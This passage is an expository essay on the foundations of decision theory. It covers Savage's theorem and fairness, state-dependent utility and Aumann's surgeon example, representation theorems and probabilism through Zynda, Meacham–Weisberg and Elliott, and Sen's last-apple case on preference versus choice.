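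Savage's theorem makes the problem easy to count. Let the states be heads and tails, and let the outcomes be S, D, S′ and D′. An act assigns one outcome to each state, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 acts. Only four describe something the mother could do:

| Act | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the gift to the son | S | S |
| Give the gift to the daughter | D | D |
| Toss, with the son on heads | S′ | D′ |
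| Toss, with the son on tails | D′ | S′ |

Savage requires all sixteen acts, including the constant act that yields S′ on both heads and tails. That act is incoherent because the son would win a fair toss however the coin landed. An act that yields S on heads and D on tails is also incoherent, because the coin decides who gets the gift, but S and D each describe a child getting it outright. Both acts contradict the descriptions of their own outcomes, whereas an act that brings about total bliss after a meteor strike is only beyond anyone's power.

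Broome uses the term "rectangular field assumption" for the assumption that every such combination is available. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, he recognized that adding fairness to the outcomes conflicts with this assumption. Savage can't simply drop the extra acts, because his method of deriving probabilities relies on them.

Even the mother's utilities depend on the impossible cases. Any real fair toss gives S′ and D′ equal chances, so we can infer only the average of their utilities from her choices between possible lotteries. An average of 1.2 is compatible with 1.2 for each, or with 1.4 for S′ and 1 for D′. To tell which is right, we would need her to compare S′ with D′ directly, or to rank lotteries that give them unequal chances. Dreier might encourage her to imagine such comparisons. She may be able to, but her answers would be evidence about what she imagines, and no choice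 could confirm them.

### News about the toss

The Bolker–Jeffrey theory largely avoids this second problem. The mother has to rank propositions such as "My son gets the gift after a fair toss", and she can evaluate that proposition as news without supposing she could guarantee it.

Jeffrey saw no need for an act corresponding to every combination of states and outcomes. In Bradley's example, someone deciding whether to take a bus may be able to make it true that she will arrive on time if traffic is light and late if it is heavy, but not the reverse. Jeffrey counts a proposition as an act only if she can make it true at will, and his theory leaves contradictions out of the ranking.

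The mother still has to describe the outcomes in enough detail. Bradley and Stefánsson show that if fairness makes no difference to the value of either child's getting the gift, the value of the toss also falls between the two on Jeffrey's weighted average. They solve this by adding propositions about what would have happened. If a fair toss lands tails and the daughter gets the gift, it is also true that the son would have got it on heads. Her getting the gift can then be more desirable than if she had been going to get it anyway. The same method can represent someone who regrets winning nothing because she could have had a certain million, so fairness and regret don't need separate labels. But Herb could also describe his dislike in terms of what he could have bought.

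If we do without Savage's impossible acts, the probabilities and desirabilities are no longer unique, as in the earlier example of dry and wet weather. Suppose the children's father will give the gift, and the mother is waiting to hear whether he will toss a coin or choose a child himself. Her ranking of the possible news could fit either a probability of 1/3 for a toss and mild disappointment if he chose a child, or a probability of 2/3 and a disappointment four times as great.

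The coin remains fair in either case, because S′ and D′ are equally desirable and each goes from a probability of 1/6 to 1/3. If she preferred S′ to D′, the odds on the coin would change as well. We could decide between the descriptions by asking her directly which events she thinks are more likely, as in Joyce's version of the theory. Savage's method instead requires her to rank acts in which her son wins a fair toss whichever way the coin lands.

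## A bet on a sick wife's survival: when betting odds are not beliefs

Even if a person can rank every act that Savage's theorem requires, the probabilities we derive from her ranking may not be her degrees of belief. Suppose Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. She has a decision theorist offer him a choice of two bets, one that pays $100 if she survives and one that pays $100 if she dies. He takes the first. By Savage's definition, he regards her survival as more likely than her death. But he may think survival and death are equally likely, or even expect her to die, and prefer the first bet because money would be worth little to him without her.

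Robert Aumann put such a case to Savage in a 1971 letter, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) added the surgeon and several variations. Exactly one probability function fits a person's preferences only if their utility is state-independent, and Smith's is not. The case is therefore a problem for anyone who relies on that uniqueness to claim that Savage's theorem identifies what people believe.

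### Trading probability against utility

Suppose Petra thinks that rain and sunshine are equally likely tomorrow, and that money is worth twice as much to her if it rains. Let x dollars have a utility of 2x in rain and x in sunshine. A bet that pays her r dollars in rain and s dollars in sunshine then has an expected utility of

0.5 × 2r + 0.5 × s = r + 0.5s.

Quentin thinks that rain has a probability of 2/3, and x dollars have a utility of x for him in any weather. For him, the same bet has an expected utility of

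2/3 × r + 1/3 × s = 2/3 × (r + 0.5s).

This is always two thirds of Petra's figure, so they rank all bets the same way. For example, both are indifferent between $50 if it rains and $100 if it is sunny. Someone who gives rain a probability of 1/5 but values money eight times as much when it rains would also make the same choices, since 0.2 × 8r + 0.8 × s = 1.6 × (r + 0.5s).

The general method is to multiply the probability of each state by some positive factor and divide the utilities in that state by the same factor. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, u(x, s) the utility of prize x in that state, and a(s) the factor. If there are finitely many states, the new probabilities and utilities are

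q(s) = a(s) × p(s) / T and v(x, s) = u(x, s) / a(s),

where T is the sum of a(s) × p(s) over all the states and ensures that the new probabilities add up to 1. The factors cancel when we multiply q by v, so the expected utility of every act is simply divided by T. To get from Petra to Quentin, we use a factor of 2 for rain and 1 for sunshine. This turns her probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 into 1 and 1/2, and dividing by T = 1.5 gives 2/3 and 1/3.

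With suitable factors, we can replace any probability function that gives every state a positive probability with any other such function. Baccelli concludes that choices in Savage's framework support only one firm inference about a person's probabilities: if she cares which prize she gets in some event, she gives that event a probability above zero.

Smith may be in the same position as Petra, with survival in place of rain. If he thinks that survival and death are equally likely, and each dollar would be worth half as much to him if his wife died, his bets fit a probability of 2/3 for her survival. A decision theorist who took this figure as his degree of belief would overstate his confidence that she will survive. To infer his beliefs from his bets, we must also assume that money would be worth as much to him whether she lives or dies, and that he has degrees of belief that obey the laws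 of probability.

### What the axioms can test

Two of Savage's axioms seem to guarantee this premise. One requires a person to rank prizes the same way whichever event occurs, except for events in which she doesn't care what she gets. The other requires her preference between bets on two events not to depend on the prizes. Baccelli tests both by varying how Smith would react to his wife's death.

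In one version, he would become more cautious if she died. His utility for money is the number of dollars if she lives and its square root if she dies, and he thinks the two are equally likely. We offer him a choice between two bets. The first pays $100 if she dies, and the second pays $100 if she lives and he draws the winning ticket from a box of five. The first is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the second 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. If the prize is $9, the first is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the second 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so his preference reverses, which violates the second axiom.

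In another version, Smith thinks his wife has a 2/3 chance of surviving, but if she died, he would give up worldly things and prefer less money to more. A prize paid on her death is therefore worse than nothing to him. He would rather bet on an impossible event, which never pays, so Savage's definition implies that he regards her death as less likely than an impossible event. This violates the first axiom.

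In these two versions, Smith's preferences violate the axioms, so we can tell that something is wrong. But they satisfy the axioms if each dollar would be worth half as much to him after his wife's death, or if he would be so devastated that no amount of money would matter to him. In the second case, Savage's function assigns her death a probability of zero, even if Smith thinks she is as likely to die as to survive. Baccelli compares him to a political expert who expects a candidate to win but would be too appalled by the result to care about winning a bet on it.

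The axioms thus concern state-independent preference, which choices can reveal. Petra's bets can show that she prefers more money to less in any weather, and that the step in utility from $0 to $50 is the same fraction of the step from $0 to $100 in rain as in sunshine. State-independent utility also requires the step from $0 to $100 to be equally large in both. Her bets can't show that, because they reveal only the step's size in each state multiplied by that state's probability. Similarly, we had no common unit for comparing Ann's utilities with Ben's.

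Simplicity might be a reason to choose Quentin's description of Petra, which also predicts her bets perfectly, as Baccelli grants. But Mrs. Smith wants to know her chances of survival, not how her husband will bet. Simplicity is a good reason to accept a slightly inaccurate assumption in a theory of behavior. Here, though, the competing descriptions fit the behavior equally well and differ about what the bettor believes.

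Simplicity also doesn't always favor a single description, as a 1990 example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane shows. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, retells it with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. Suppose a euro will be worth $1 if a certain bill passes and $2 if it fails. Vera values each additional dollar as much as the last, and she is indifferent between $100 if the bill passes and $100 if it fails. She is therefore indifferent between €200 if it passes and €100 if it fails. If we assume that a dollar has the same utility in both states, her probability that the bill passes is 1/2. If we assume this of a euro instead, her probability is 1/3. The two assumptions can't both be true, but each fits all her choices and gives a state-independent utility function for prizes in that currency.

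Vera may tell us that she thinks in dollars, or that she spends her money on things with fixed dollar prices. Either would be a good reason to prefer the first assumption. But we would then be learning how much she values prizes in each state from her or from general knowledge, not from her bets.

Ramsey's method of measuring belief does not avoid the difficulty. It starts from an event with a probability of one half. Some of his followers identify such an event by taking a bet that gives one prize if the event occurs and another if it doesn't, and checking that the person doesn't mind if the prizes are swapped. Baccelli points out that she would be just as indifferent to the swap if she gave the event a probability of 1/3 and everything were worth twice as much to her if it occurred. Ramsey himself required that the person not care whether the event occurs. In Baccelli's view, this requirement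 is meant to ensure that a prize is worth the same to her either way, so it assumes the problem is already solved.

### Savage's reply

Baccelli reports that Savage replied to Aumann that the outcomes in this case need to be described more fully. Smith's prizes are outcomes such as "$50 and my wife has survived" and "$50 and my wife has died", not just sums of money, and there is nothing odd about giving these different utilities.

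This is the same strategy as including the fairness of a toss in its result, and it also requires impossible acts. To compare the probabilities of her survival and her death, Savage's method needs two bets with the same prize, one won if she survives and the other if she dies. But the prize is an outcome that already specifies whether she lives, so at least one of the bets is impossible.

Baccelli also objects that the reply excludes too much. If every outcome includes its state, valuing money more in one state than in another can never count as a violation of Savage's two axioms. Yet economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, and this causes no trouble as long as they aren't trying to identify beliefs.

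### Hypothetical lotteries

If the bets don't contain enough information, we can add a second ranking, as Karni and Schmeidler (1980) do in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. The person also ranks lotteries in which each prize pairs an ordinary prize with a state. Each lottery specifies the chances of the states, so she can set her own beliefs aside when she ranks them.

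Suppose Smith's best outcome is having $100 with his wife alive, and his worst is having nothing with his wife dead. We give these utilities of 1 and 0, as we did with Ana's holidays. He says that having nothing with his wife alive is as good as a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst, so its utility is 0.5. He says that having $100 with his wife dead is only as good as a 25% chance of the best and a 75% chance of the worst, so its utility is 0.25. An extra $100 therefore adds 0.5 if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. If his utility is linear in money in each state, $50 if she lives also adds 0.25. When offered the real bets, he is indifferent between $50 on her survival and $100 on her death. Since these prizes add the same utility, he must think her survival and death are equally likely, whereas Savage's method would have given her survival a probability of 2/3.

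This works only if the two rankings agree. When two hypothetical lotteries differ only in what Smith gets if his wife dies, he must rank them as he ranks the corresponding bets, unless he regards her death as impossible. Karni and Schmeidler prove that if he also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in both rankings and cares which prize he gets in each state, exactly one probability function fits the two rankings together. We still can't find the devastated husband's probability, but we can now tell that he ignores bets on his wife's death because money would mean nothing to him if she died, and not because he thinks she can't die.

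Karni and Schmeidler defend these comparisons with the example of a football fan who can go to an open stadium or watch at home. Before he hears the forecast, he can decide what he would do if the chance of rain were 15%. They admit that it is harder to imagine choosing between the stadium in the rain and the living room on a sunny day. But they think we can make such comparisons, and they point out that people sometimes reveal them through their actions. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes his chances of survival, and so shows that he prefers one combination of prizes and chances to another.

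Baccelli is more doubtful. When two lotteries give the states the same chances, a preference between them at least shows what Smith would choose if he had those beliefs. But in his answers above, Smith compared a world in which his wife is certain to be dead with one in which she may live, and he can't act on both beliefs at once. We need such comparisons, because rankings under any one set of chances still allow the same rescaling as before. Each hypothetical lottery is at least coherent, unlike the acts in Savage's reply, but no choice could reveal some of the preferences between these lotteries.

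In several other theories, including one Karni published in 2007, people rank acts conditional on events. Smith might compare receiving $100, given that his wife lives, with receiving $200, given that she dies. This also requires him to compare prospects that rest on conflicting beliefs. Karni and Schmeidler noticed a further drawback in Fishburn's 1973 version, which doesn't allow every outcome under one event to be better than every outcome under another. Smith would rather have his wife and no money than $100 without her, so if $100 is the largest prize, the theory doesn't apply to him.

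### Bets on something one can influence

The economist Jacques Drèze looked for the missing information in real choices. His example is an archer who bets on his own shots. If we offer the archer $100 for missing the target, he may miss on purpose, so his bets are ordinarily poor evidence of how good he thinks he is. But Drèze realized in 1961 that the archer's influence over the outcome can also help us separate beliefs from utilities.

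Suppose the archer thinks that he has a 0.8 chance of hitting the target if he tries to hit it and a 0.1 chance if he tries to miss, and that either effort costs him nothing. His choices fit these probabilities and a utility for money that is the same after a hit as after a miss. To redescribe him as we redescribed Petra, we would multiply the probability of a hit by some factor c and the probability of a miss by some factor d, and divide the utilities to compensate. The new probabilities must add up to 1 whichever way he shoots, so

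0.8c + 0.2d = 1 and 0.1c + 0.9d = 1.

The only solution is c = d = 1, which changes nothing. If he could shoot in only one way, we would have only the first equation, and c = 0.5 and d = 3 would also satisfy it. His probability of a hit would then be 0.4. With more states, he needs more ways of influencing them. Baccelli shows that it is enough to have as many linearly independent probability functions as there are states, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

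The argument assumes that the utility of a prize in a given state doesn't depend on which bet the archer has accepted. Otherwise we could use different factors for different bets, and the problem would return. It also assumes that his efforts don't reduce his utility, or all reduce it equally. In Drèze's theory we don't observe these efforts, whereas Karni's 2011 models represent the actions explicitly. Neither approach helps if someone else is operating on Smith's wife, because nothing Smith does affects her chances. *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, a survey that Drèze co-wrote, accepts that choices in such situations don't identify probabilities and suggests using hypothetical preferences.

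### A solution for people who don't maximize expected utility

Baccelli argues that Drèze's method depends on a person using different probabilities to evaluate different acts, not on her influencing the states. Many rivals of expected utility theory allow her to use different probabilities even when she has no such influence. Suppose Tara thinks that the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over that range. She uses 0.3 for a bet on rain and 0.6 for a bet on sunshine. If her utility for money is the same in both states, a redescription must satisfy 0.3c + 0.7d = 1 and 0.6c + 0.4d = 1, and again the only solution is c = d = 1. Her choices therefore determine the whole range, assuming that utilities don't vary from bet to bet.

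Baccelli shows that the choices Drèze attributes to someone with influence are the same as those of an optimist without influence who judges each bet by its highest expected utility over a range of probabilities. So we can't tell from the archer's bets alone whether the archer has influence or is such an optimist.

Tara's range may not represent only her beliefs. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.7, but is less pessimistic than Tara, might act on the narrower range. Baccelli acknowledges that such ranges seem to combine belief with aversion to uncertainty. The method also doesn't help with Petra, who has a single probability for rain and maximizes expected utility, so beliefs are hardest to recover from the choices of people who follow the standard theory. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, adds that preferences like Petra's have infinitely many further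 representations if the probabilities or utilities may also depend on the act.

Some decision theorists have stopped trying to separate how likely a state is from how much a prize would matter in it. They assign each prize in each state a single value that combines the two, which is enough to predict many kinds of economic behavior. Robert Nau, who defends this approach, thinks that if we want a person's true probabilities, we have to treat them as basic and rely on what the person tells us. Economists have generally preferred bets to verbal reports because they want to find the beliefs on which people are prepared to act. Smith might give his wife a comforting answer if she asked him about the operation. But even if he bets honestly, she can't learn what he thinks of her chances from his bets unless she also knows how much money would matter to him without her.

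## Two people with the same preferences and different degrees of belief

Suppose that money matters as much to a person in one state of the world as in any other, so that Mr. Smith's problem doesn't arise. Her bets may still fail to show what her degrees of belief are, because we also need to know how she combines them with her utilities. The philosopher Lyle Zynda illustrated this in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) with two people called Leonard and Maurice. (This Maurice is not Broome's traveller.)

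Leonard's degrees of belief are probabilities, and he maximizes expected utility. Maurice has the same utilities, but instead of probabilities he has "believabilities", which run from 1 for what he is sure is false to 10 for what he is sure is true. If Leonard gives something a probability of p, Maurice gives it a believability of b = 9p + 1.

Before someone rolls a fair die, Leonard gives each face a probability of 1/6 and an even number a probability of 1/2. Maurice gives each face a believability of 9 × 1/6 + 1 = 2.5 and an even number a believability of 9 × 1/2 + 1 = 5.5. Leonard's probabilities for 2, 4 and 6 add up to his probability for an even number, as the laws of probability require. Maurice's believabilities for the same faces add up to 7.5, not the 5.5 he gives an even number, so they are not additive.

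Maurice doesn't maximize expected utility either. For each event that matters to an act, he multiplies the event's believability by the utility of the outcome and then subtracts that utility once. The value of the act is the sum of the results:

[b(E₁) × u₁ − u₁] + [b(E₂) × u₂ − u₂] + …

A bet has a utility of 6 if the die lands on an even number and −4 if it lands on an odd number. Leonard values it at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1. Maurice values it at (5.5 × 6 − 6) + (5.5 × (−4) + 4) = 27 − 18 = 9. A second bet has a utility of 12 if the die lands on six and 0 otherwise. Leonard values it at 2 and Maurice at 2.5 × 12 − 12 = 18, so both prefer it to the first bet.

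Maurice's figure is always nine times Leonard's, because (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu. The subtraction also means he gets the same result however finely he divides the possibilities. If he considers the three even faces separately in the first bet, each contributes 2.5 × 6 − 6 = 9, and the total is again 27.

Leonard and Maurice therefore rank all acts the same way, and if Leonard's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, so do Maurice's. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness part of Savage's theorem, because Maurice's believabilities aren't a probability function and he uses them in a different rule.

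### The argument for probabilism

Probabilism is the view that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Many philosophers have defended it with an argument from representation theorems:

1. A rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent her as maximizing expected utility with exactly one probability function.
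3. If we can represent her in this way, that probability function describes her degrees of belief.
4. Therefore, a rational person's degrees of belief are probabilities.

The second premise is the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, call the third premise Representation Accuracy, a name they take from the philosopher David Christensen. It is the Reality Condition applied to degrees of belief, and Maurice's case challenges it. The theorem assigns him Leonard's probabilities, but if his degrees of belief are believabilities, those probabilities don't describe them.

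The argument is easy to mistake for a proof because "we can represent her as having probabilities" sounds like "she has probabilities", but the first doesn't imply the second. As Meacham and Weisberg point out, we can also represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, even though it isn't one.

Whether Maurice is a counterexample depends on what degrees of belief are. Realists think degrees of belief are states of mind that exist independently of a person's preferences and help to cause them. If so, two people with the same preferences might differ in their degrees of belief. Antirealists think we are only describing someone's preferences in a convenient way when we attribute degrees of belief to her, so they can use Leonard's numbers for Maurice without getting anything wrong.

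Zynda also considers a weak form of realism, on which the only real features of a person's degrees of belief are those shared by all the numbers that fit her preferences. Leonard and Maurice are both more confident of an even number than of a six, so this comparison is real, but additivity isn't because only Leonard's numbers have it. Zynda concludes that the argument can support probabilism only if we understand degrees of belief in an antirealist or purely qualitative way, or if something else, such as simplicity, shows that the probabilistic description is the true one.

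### Can the theorems define belief?

Meacham and Weisberg criticize philosophers who use representation theorems to define degrees of belief and utility, and those who use them to justify norms, including probabilism. Anyone who identifies Maurice's degrees of belief with the probabilities the theorem assigns him must say whether this is an empirical claim about his mind or a stipulation about words. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the empirical claim is unjustified and the stipulation is uninteresting.

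The boldest empirical claim is that ordinary people satisfy the axioms, and that the resulting functions describe what they believe and want. But many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, and won't make the same trip to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could say that the first bargain gives them more satisfaction, but if we count every habit and impulse as utility, then utility is just whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain, and it is trivial that people maximize it. Beliefs are also connected to much besides preference. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may leave the room rather than brush one off her desk, because her fear interferes with the effect of her belief.

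Meacham and Weisberg also cite the Allais choices. The experimental results on these choices are more mixed than they suggest, but the theorem applies only to people who satisfy the axioms in all their preferences, and few psychologists think people do.

Rivals such as prospect theory fit the evidence better than expected utility theory and are no less abstract. Even if expected utility theory is approximately true of people, an approximation can't provide the precise definition of belief that we were looking for. It yields only rough truths we already knew, for example that people tend to risk more on what they are more confident of.

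A still weaker claim is that if our preferences did satisfy the axioms, the theorem's functions would describe our minds. Nobody has studied such people, so no evidence supports this claim or conflicts with it. There are many ways to satisfy the axioms, including Maurice's. Meacham and Weisberg compare the claim to saying that if we were perfect utilitarians, we would have no bodily desires. That might be true, but we might instead have very strong wills, or feel a strong bond of friendship with everyone.

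In one of their examples, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before. The example may be impossible, because a state that had no influence on preference may not count as a belief, but that is a further premise about belief and doesn't follow from the theorem.

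We could instead stipulate that "degree of belief" means whatever probability the theorem assigns. Nobody can refute a stipulation, but under this one, people who violate the axioms have no degrees of belief, so we can't use the term to explain or criticize what they do. The stipulated notion is also a poor replacement for the ordinary one. Scientists sometimes replace a vague concept with a precise one, but a good replacement has to apply to most of the same cases, and this one doesn't apply to most people.

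### Jones pours away his whisky

The argument for probabilism depends on Representation Accuracy, even though it may seem safer than the definition because it concerns only rational people, who satisfy the axioms according to its first premise.

Suppose that drinking the glass of whisky in front of him has the highest expected utility of Jones's options, given his beliefs and desires. He prefers to pour it down the sink, and does so. If his preferences as a whole satisfy the axioms, they are the preferences of some possible expected utility maximizer, perhaps a puritan who hates whisky. Jones would then meet every requirement the axioms impose, even though he acts against his own beliefs and desires.

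Representation Accuracy would rule Jones out, because we could then infer from the theorem that he hates whisky. But Meacham and Weisberg raise the same dilemma here. If Representation Accuracy is an empirical claim, it is about people we have never observed. If we make it true by definition, nobody can break the rule it is supposed to help justify. People who violate the axioms have no degrees of belief in the new sense, so the rule doesn't apply to them, and everyone else obeys it automatically.

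One could accept the gap and conclude only that we ought to act as if we had probabilities and maximized expected utility. Jones does act this way. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this conclusion just restates the first premise, since acting as if we maximized expected utility is the same as having preferences that satisfy the axioms.

### Christensen's weaker premise

Christensen agrees that Representation Accuracy is false as a description of people, and proposes replacing it with a norm that Meacham and Weisberg call Informed Preference. Under this norm, someone who is more confident of one event than another ought to prefer a bet on the first when both bets offer the same desirable prize. Savage treated this link between confidence and betting as a definition, whereas Christensen thinks people can violate it but are irrational when they do.

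The argument for probabilism assumes that a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms and that her degrees of belief match those preferences. Her degrees of belief would have to be probabilities if nothing except a probability function could match her preferences.

But Maurice meets both requirements. He gives an even number a higher believability than a six, and he would rather bet on it. Any set of numbers that ranks events in the same order as Leonard's probabilities would also meet them. Meacham and Weisberg's own example replaces each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. An impossible event then gets −1, each face of the die −0.8, and an even number 0. The theorem shows that only one *probability* function matches the preferences, but Christensen's argument requires the stronger claim that no other function of any kind matches them.

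His norm supports a weaker conclusion about the order of a person's degrees of belief. For example, if she is more confident of A than of B, and C is incompatible with both, she ought to be more confident of "A or C" than of "B or C". The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed this as an axiom, and it excludes some rival theories of rational belief. Meacham and Weisberg don't find the argument useful, because de Finetti's axiom is more plausible than the preference axioms from which it would follow. Someone who doubts his axiom is unlikely to be persuaded by the preference axioms.

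### Is order all there is?

If weak realism is right, this weaker conclusion is all that a defender of probabilism could want, since there is nothing more to degrees of belief than their order. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that we need to know how much more confident people are of one thing than of another. You would quickly decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush's being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush's being an alien and Dick Cheney's being one. The size of the difference in confidence helps to explain how long you take, and the order alone doesn't tell us that size. Nor does it let us compare how confident two people are of the same thing.

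Leonard's and Maurice's preferences contain information about size. Both men are indifferent between a bet with a utility of 30 if a die lands on six and a bet with a utility of 10 if it lands on an even number (and 0 otherwise in each case). Leonard values each bet at 5, and Maurice values each at 45. An even number therefore counts three times as much as a six when either man weighs it against utility, although Maurice's believability for an even number (5.5) is only 2.2 times his believability for a six (2.5).

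In his draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Edward Elliott uses this kind of structure to defend a different form of realism. He thinks degrees of belief are real and help cause preferences, but that Leonard's and Maurice's numbers are two ways of writing down the same degrees of belief.

He compares this to measuring length. We normally assign numbers to lengths so that when we lay two rods end to end, their combined length is the sum of their numbers. But we could replace each length of x meters with 10 to the power of x. Rods of 1 and 2 meters would then get 10 and 100, and together they would get 1,000, the product of the two. The rods would be the same, but we would have to rewrite every physical law that involves length. In Elliott's view, Maurice's rule is expected utility with probabilities written as 9p + 1.

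Elliott counts two theories as equivalent if we can translate the degrees of belief of one into those of the other, number by number, and do the same for utilities, without changing the resulting preferences. The two translations must be independent, so that any degrees of belief can go with any utilities. Maurice passes this test because we can turn p into 9p + 1 and leave the utilities unchanged.

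Other people who share Leonard's preferences don't pass. Suppose Olga's degrees of belief are the square roots of Leonard's probabilities, about 0.41 for each face and 0.71 for an even number, and she evaluates bets by Buchak's formula with r(p) = p². Squaring her degrees of belief gives Leonard's probabilities, so she makes all the same choices. But Elliott thinks that on the usual reading of such theories, she differs from Leonard psychologically, because she is more confident of each of these events and also more cautious. Petra and Quentin differ psychologically too, since no translation can turn Quentin's single utility for a dollar into Petra's two.

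If Elliott is right, Maurice is not a counterexample to probabilism, since a probability function describes his degrees of belief accurately. The philosopher Alan Hájek had given what he called a flat-footed reply to this kind of defense, that a non-additive function is by definition not a probability function. Elliott answers that this matters only if a person's degrees of belief have just one correct numerical description, which nobody requires of lengths. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly treats the range from 0 to 1 as a convention rather than a norm of rationality.

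Representation Accuracy still faces an objection, however, because Olga can replace Maurice as the example. The theorem assigns her a probability of 0.5 for an even number, but her degree of belief is 0.71, and a change of notation can't reconcile the two. We can use Elliott's test to identify which descriptions are rivals, but we can't determine from a person's choices which rival is true of her.

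Simplicity might favor Leonard's theory, since it has no risk function. But as with Petra, the simpler description of someone's choices need not be the true description of her beliefs. Simplicity would be poor evidence against Olga's sincere report that she is confident of an even number but hates risk. If she is right about herself, the simplicity of Leonard's theory doesn't show that she is irrational.

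### Interpreting and predicting people

The philosopher Patrick Maher would deny that there is anything left to find out about a person's degrees of belief once we know their preferences. He holds that attributions of probability and utility are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view, called interpretivism, to have a certain degree of belief is to have preferences that are best interpreted by attributing that degree of belief. Representation Accuracy is then true because of what it means to have a degree of belief. Zynda himself combined weak realism with Maher's view.

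If interpretivists are right, degrees of belief can't explain preferences in the ordinary way. We say that a woman bet on the Broncos because she was confident they would win, but if her confidence is only a way of describing her bets, it can't be what led her to make them. Interpretivists must also either say that Petra and Quentin don't really disagree about the weather or consider more than their preferences. Elliott rejects Maher's view for the first reason, since he thinks degrees of belief come before preferences and help produce them.

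Many economists want only to predict what people choose, and say that people behave "as if" they maximized expected utility. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, defend a careful version of this view. They distinguish a model's predictions from its story, which in Savage's theory is that people form probabilities and choose the act with the highest expected utility. They find this story intuitive but don't believe that it is literally true, and the predictions can hold even if people never calculate expected utilities. The representation theorem states exactly what those predictions are. This precision helped Daniel Ellsberg describe choices that Savage's theory can't accommodate, and he was surprised to discover that they violated the sure-thing principle.

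Meacham and Weisberg's evidence does little to undermine this project. Dekel and Lipman give the example of a man who buys insurance and also plays poker with his friends. His poker playing conflicts with a model in which he cares only about money and always avoids risk, but the model may still predict which insurance he will buy.

The descriptions of Leonard and Maurice would then be two stories about the same model. Dekel and Lipman think the choice of story matters because it affects how we extend a model to new cases. Suppose both men learn that the die landed on an even number. Leonard divides 1/6 by 1/2 and gives a six a probability of 1/3, which corresponds to a believability of 4. Someone who took Maurice's story literally might expect him to divide 2.5 by 5.5 and multiply by 10, so that certainty still gets 10. He would then give a six a believability of about 4.5, and the two men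 would no longer bet alike.

This "as if" reading requires no assumptions about anyone's mind, and it is enough for much of economics. But it does not support probabilism, which is a claim about what people ought to believe.

### Starting with probabilities

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, avoids the gap between representation and reality by taking a person's probabilities and utilities as given, rather than deriving them from her preferences, and asking which preferences she ought to have. His basic norm is dominance, which requires her to prefer an act that is better whatever happens. He then adds conditions under which she should be indifferent between two acts.

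For example, one possible condition is that moving a unit of utility between equally probable states doesn't change how good an act is. An act with a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails is then as good as an act with 5 either way. The second act is better than one with 4 either way, by dominance, so the first is too. Expected utility gives the same ranking, but we reached it without constructing anyone's utilities from her preferences.

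Dominance can also rank acts whose expected utilities are infinite. If every dollar has the same utility, the coin-tossing game that Cramer discussed has infinite expected utility, and so does the same game with an extra dollar added to every prize. Expected utility can't rank one above the other, but the second game is better however the coin lands.

Easwaran acknowledges that his theory needs assumptions about as strong as those of the classical one, although he can weaken them slightly without proving a new theorem. Buchak would reject the condition about moving utility between states, because it rules out caution about the spread of outcomes. The theory applies to Jones, who really has the beliefs and desires that make drinking the whisky the better act, and who therefore ought to drink it. But the theory starts with probabilities, so it can't show that Jones's degrees of belief ought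 to be probabilities. Easwaran suggests that his approach suits philosophers who defend probabilism by appeal to the accuracy of beliefs, and so don't need to derive it from preferences.

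## A guest and the last apple: preference and choice

Economists who only want to predict behavior often use "she prefers A to B" to mean that she chooses A over B. If preferences are choices, the representation theorems are about behavior, and some readers think the theorems themselves show this. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993) gives an example of how preference and choice can differ.

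Suppose a guest at a dinner party sees that the last apple in the fruit bowl is a red one. She would enjoy it, but she leaves it because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If the bowl had also held a green apple, she would have taken the red one.

Her choices violate a condition named after the statistician Herman Chernoff. If a person chooses x from a menu and rejects y, she must not choose y from a larger menu that still contains x. When the guest can take the red apple or nothing, she takes nothing. When we add the green apple, she takes the red one, although she could still take nothing. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) describe this condition as one of the weakest in the literature on consistent choice in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. Theorists often treat such conditions as requirements of rationality.

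The guest's choices make sense. She wants an apple, but she cares more about being polite. When there are two apples in the bowl, she can take one and still be polite, but she can't when there is only one.

A guest's choice can depend on more than the number of apples. *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) describes a guest, Mike, who leaves the last apple on the plate but would accept it if the host handed it to him. When another guest, who is drunk, hands it to him and yells "to hell with good manners", Mike is ashamed and declines. In all three situations he can have an apple or go without, so no rule based only on his options can predict what he will do. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) explains such cases by suggesting that people may care about the process of choosing, including who makes the choice.

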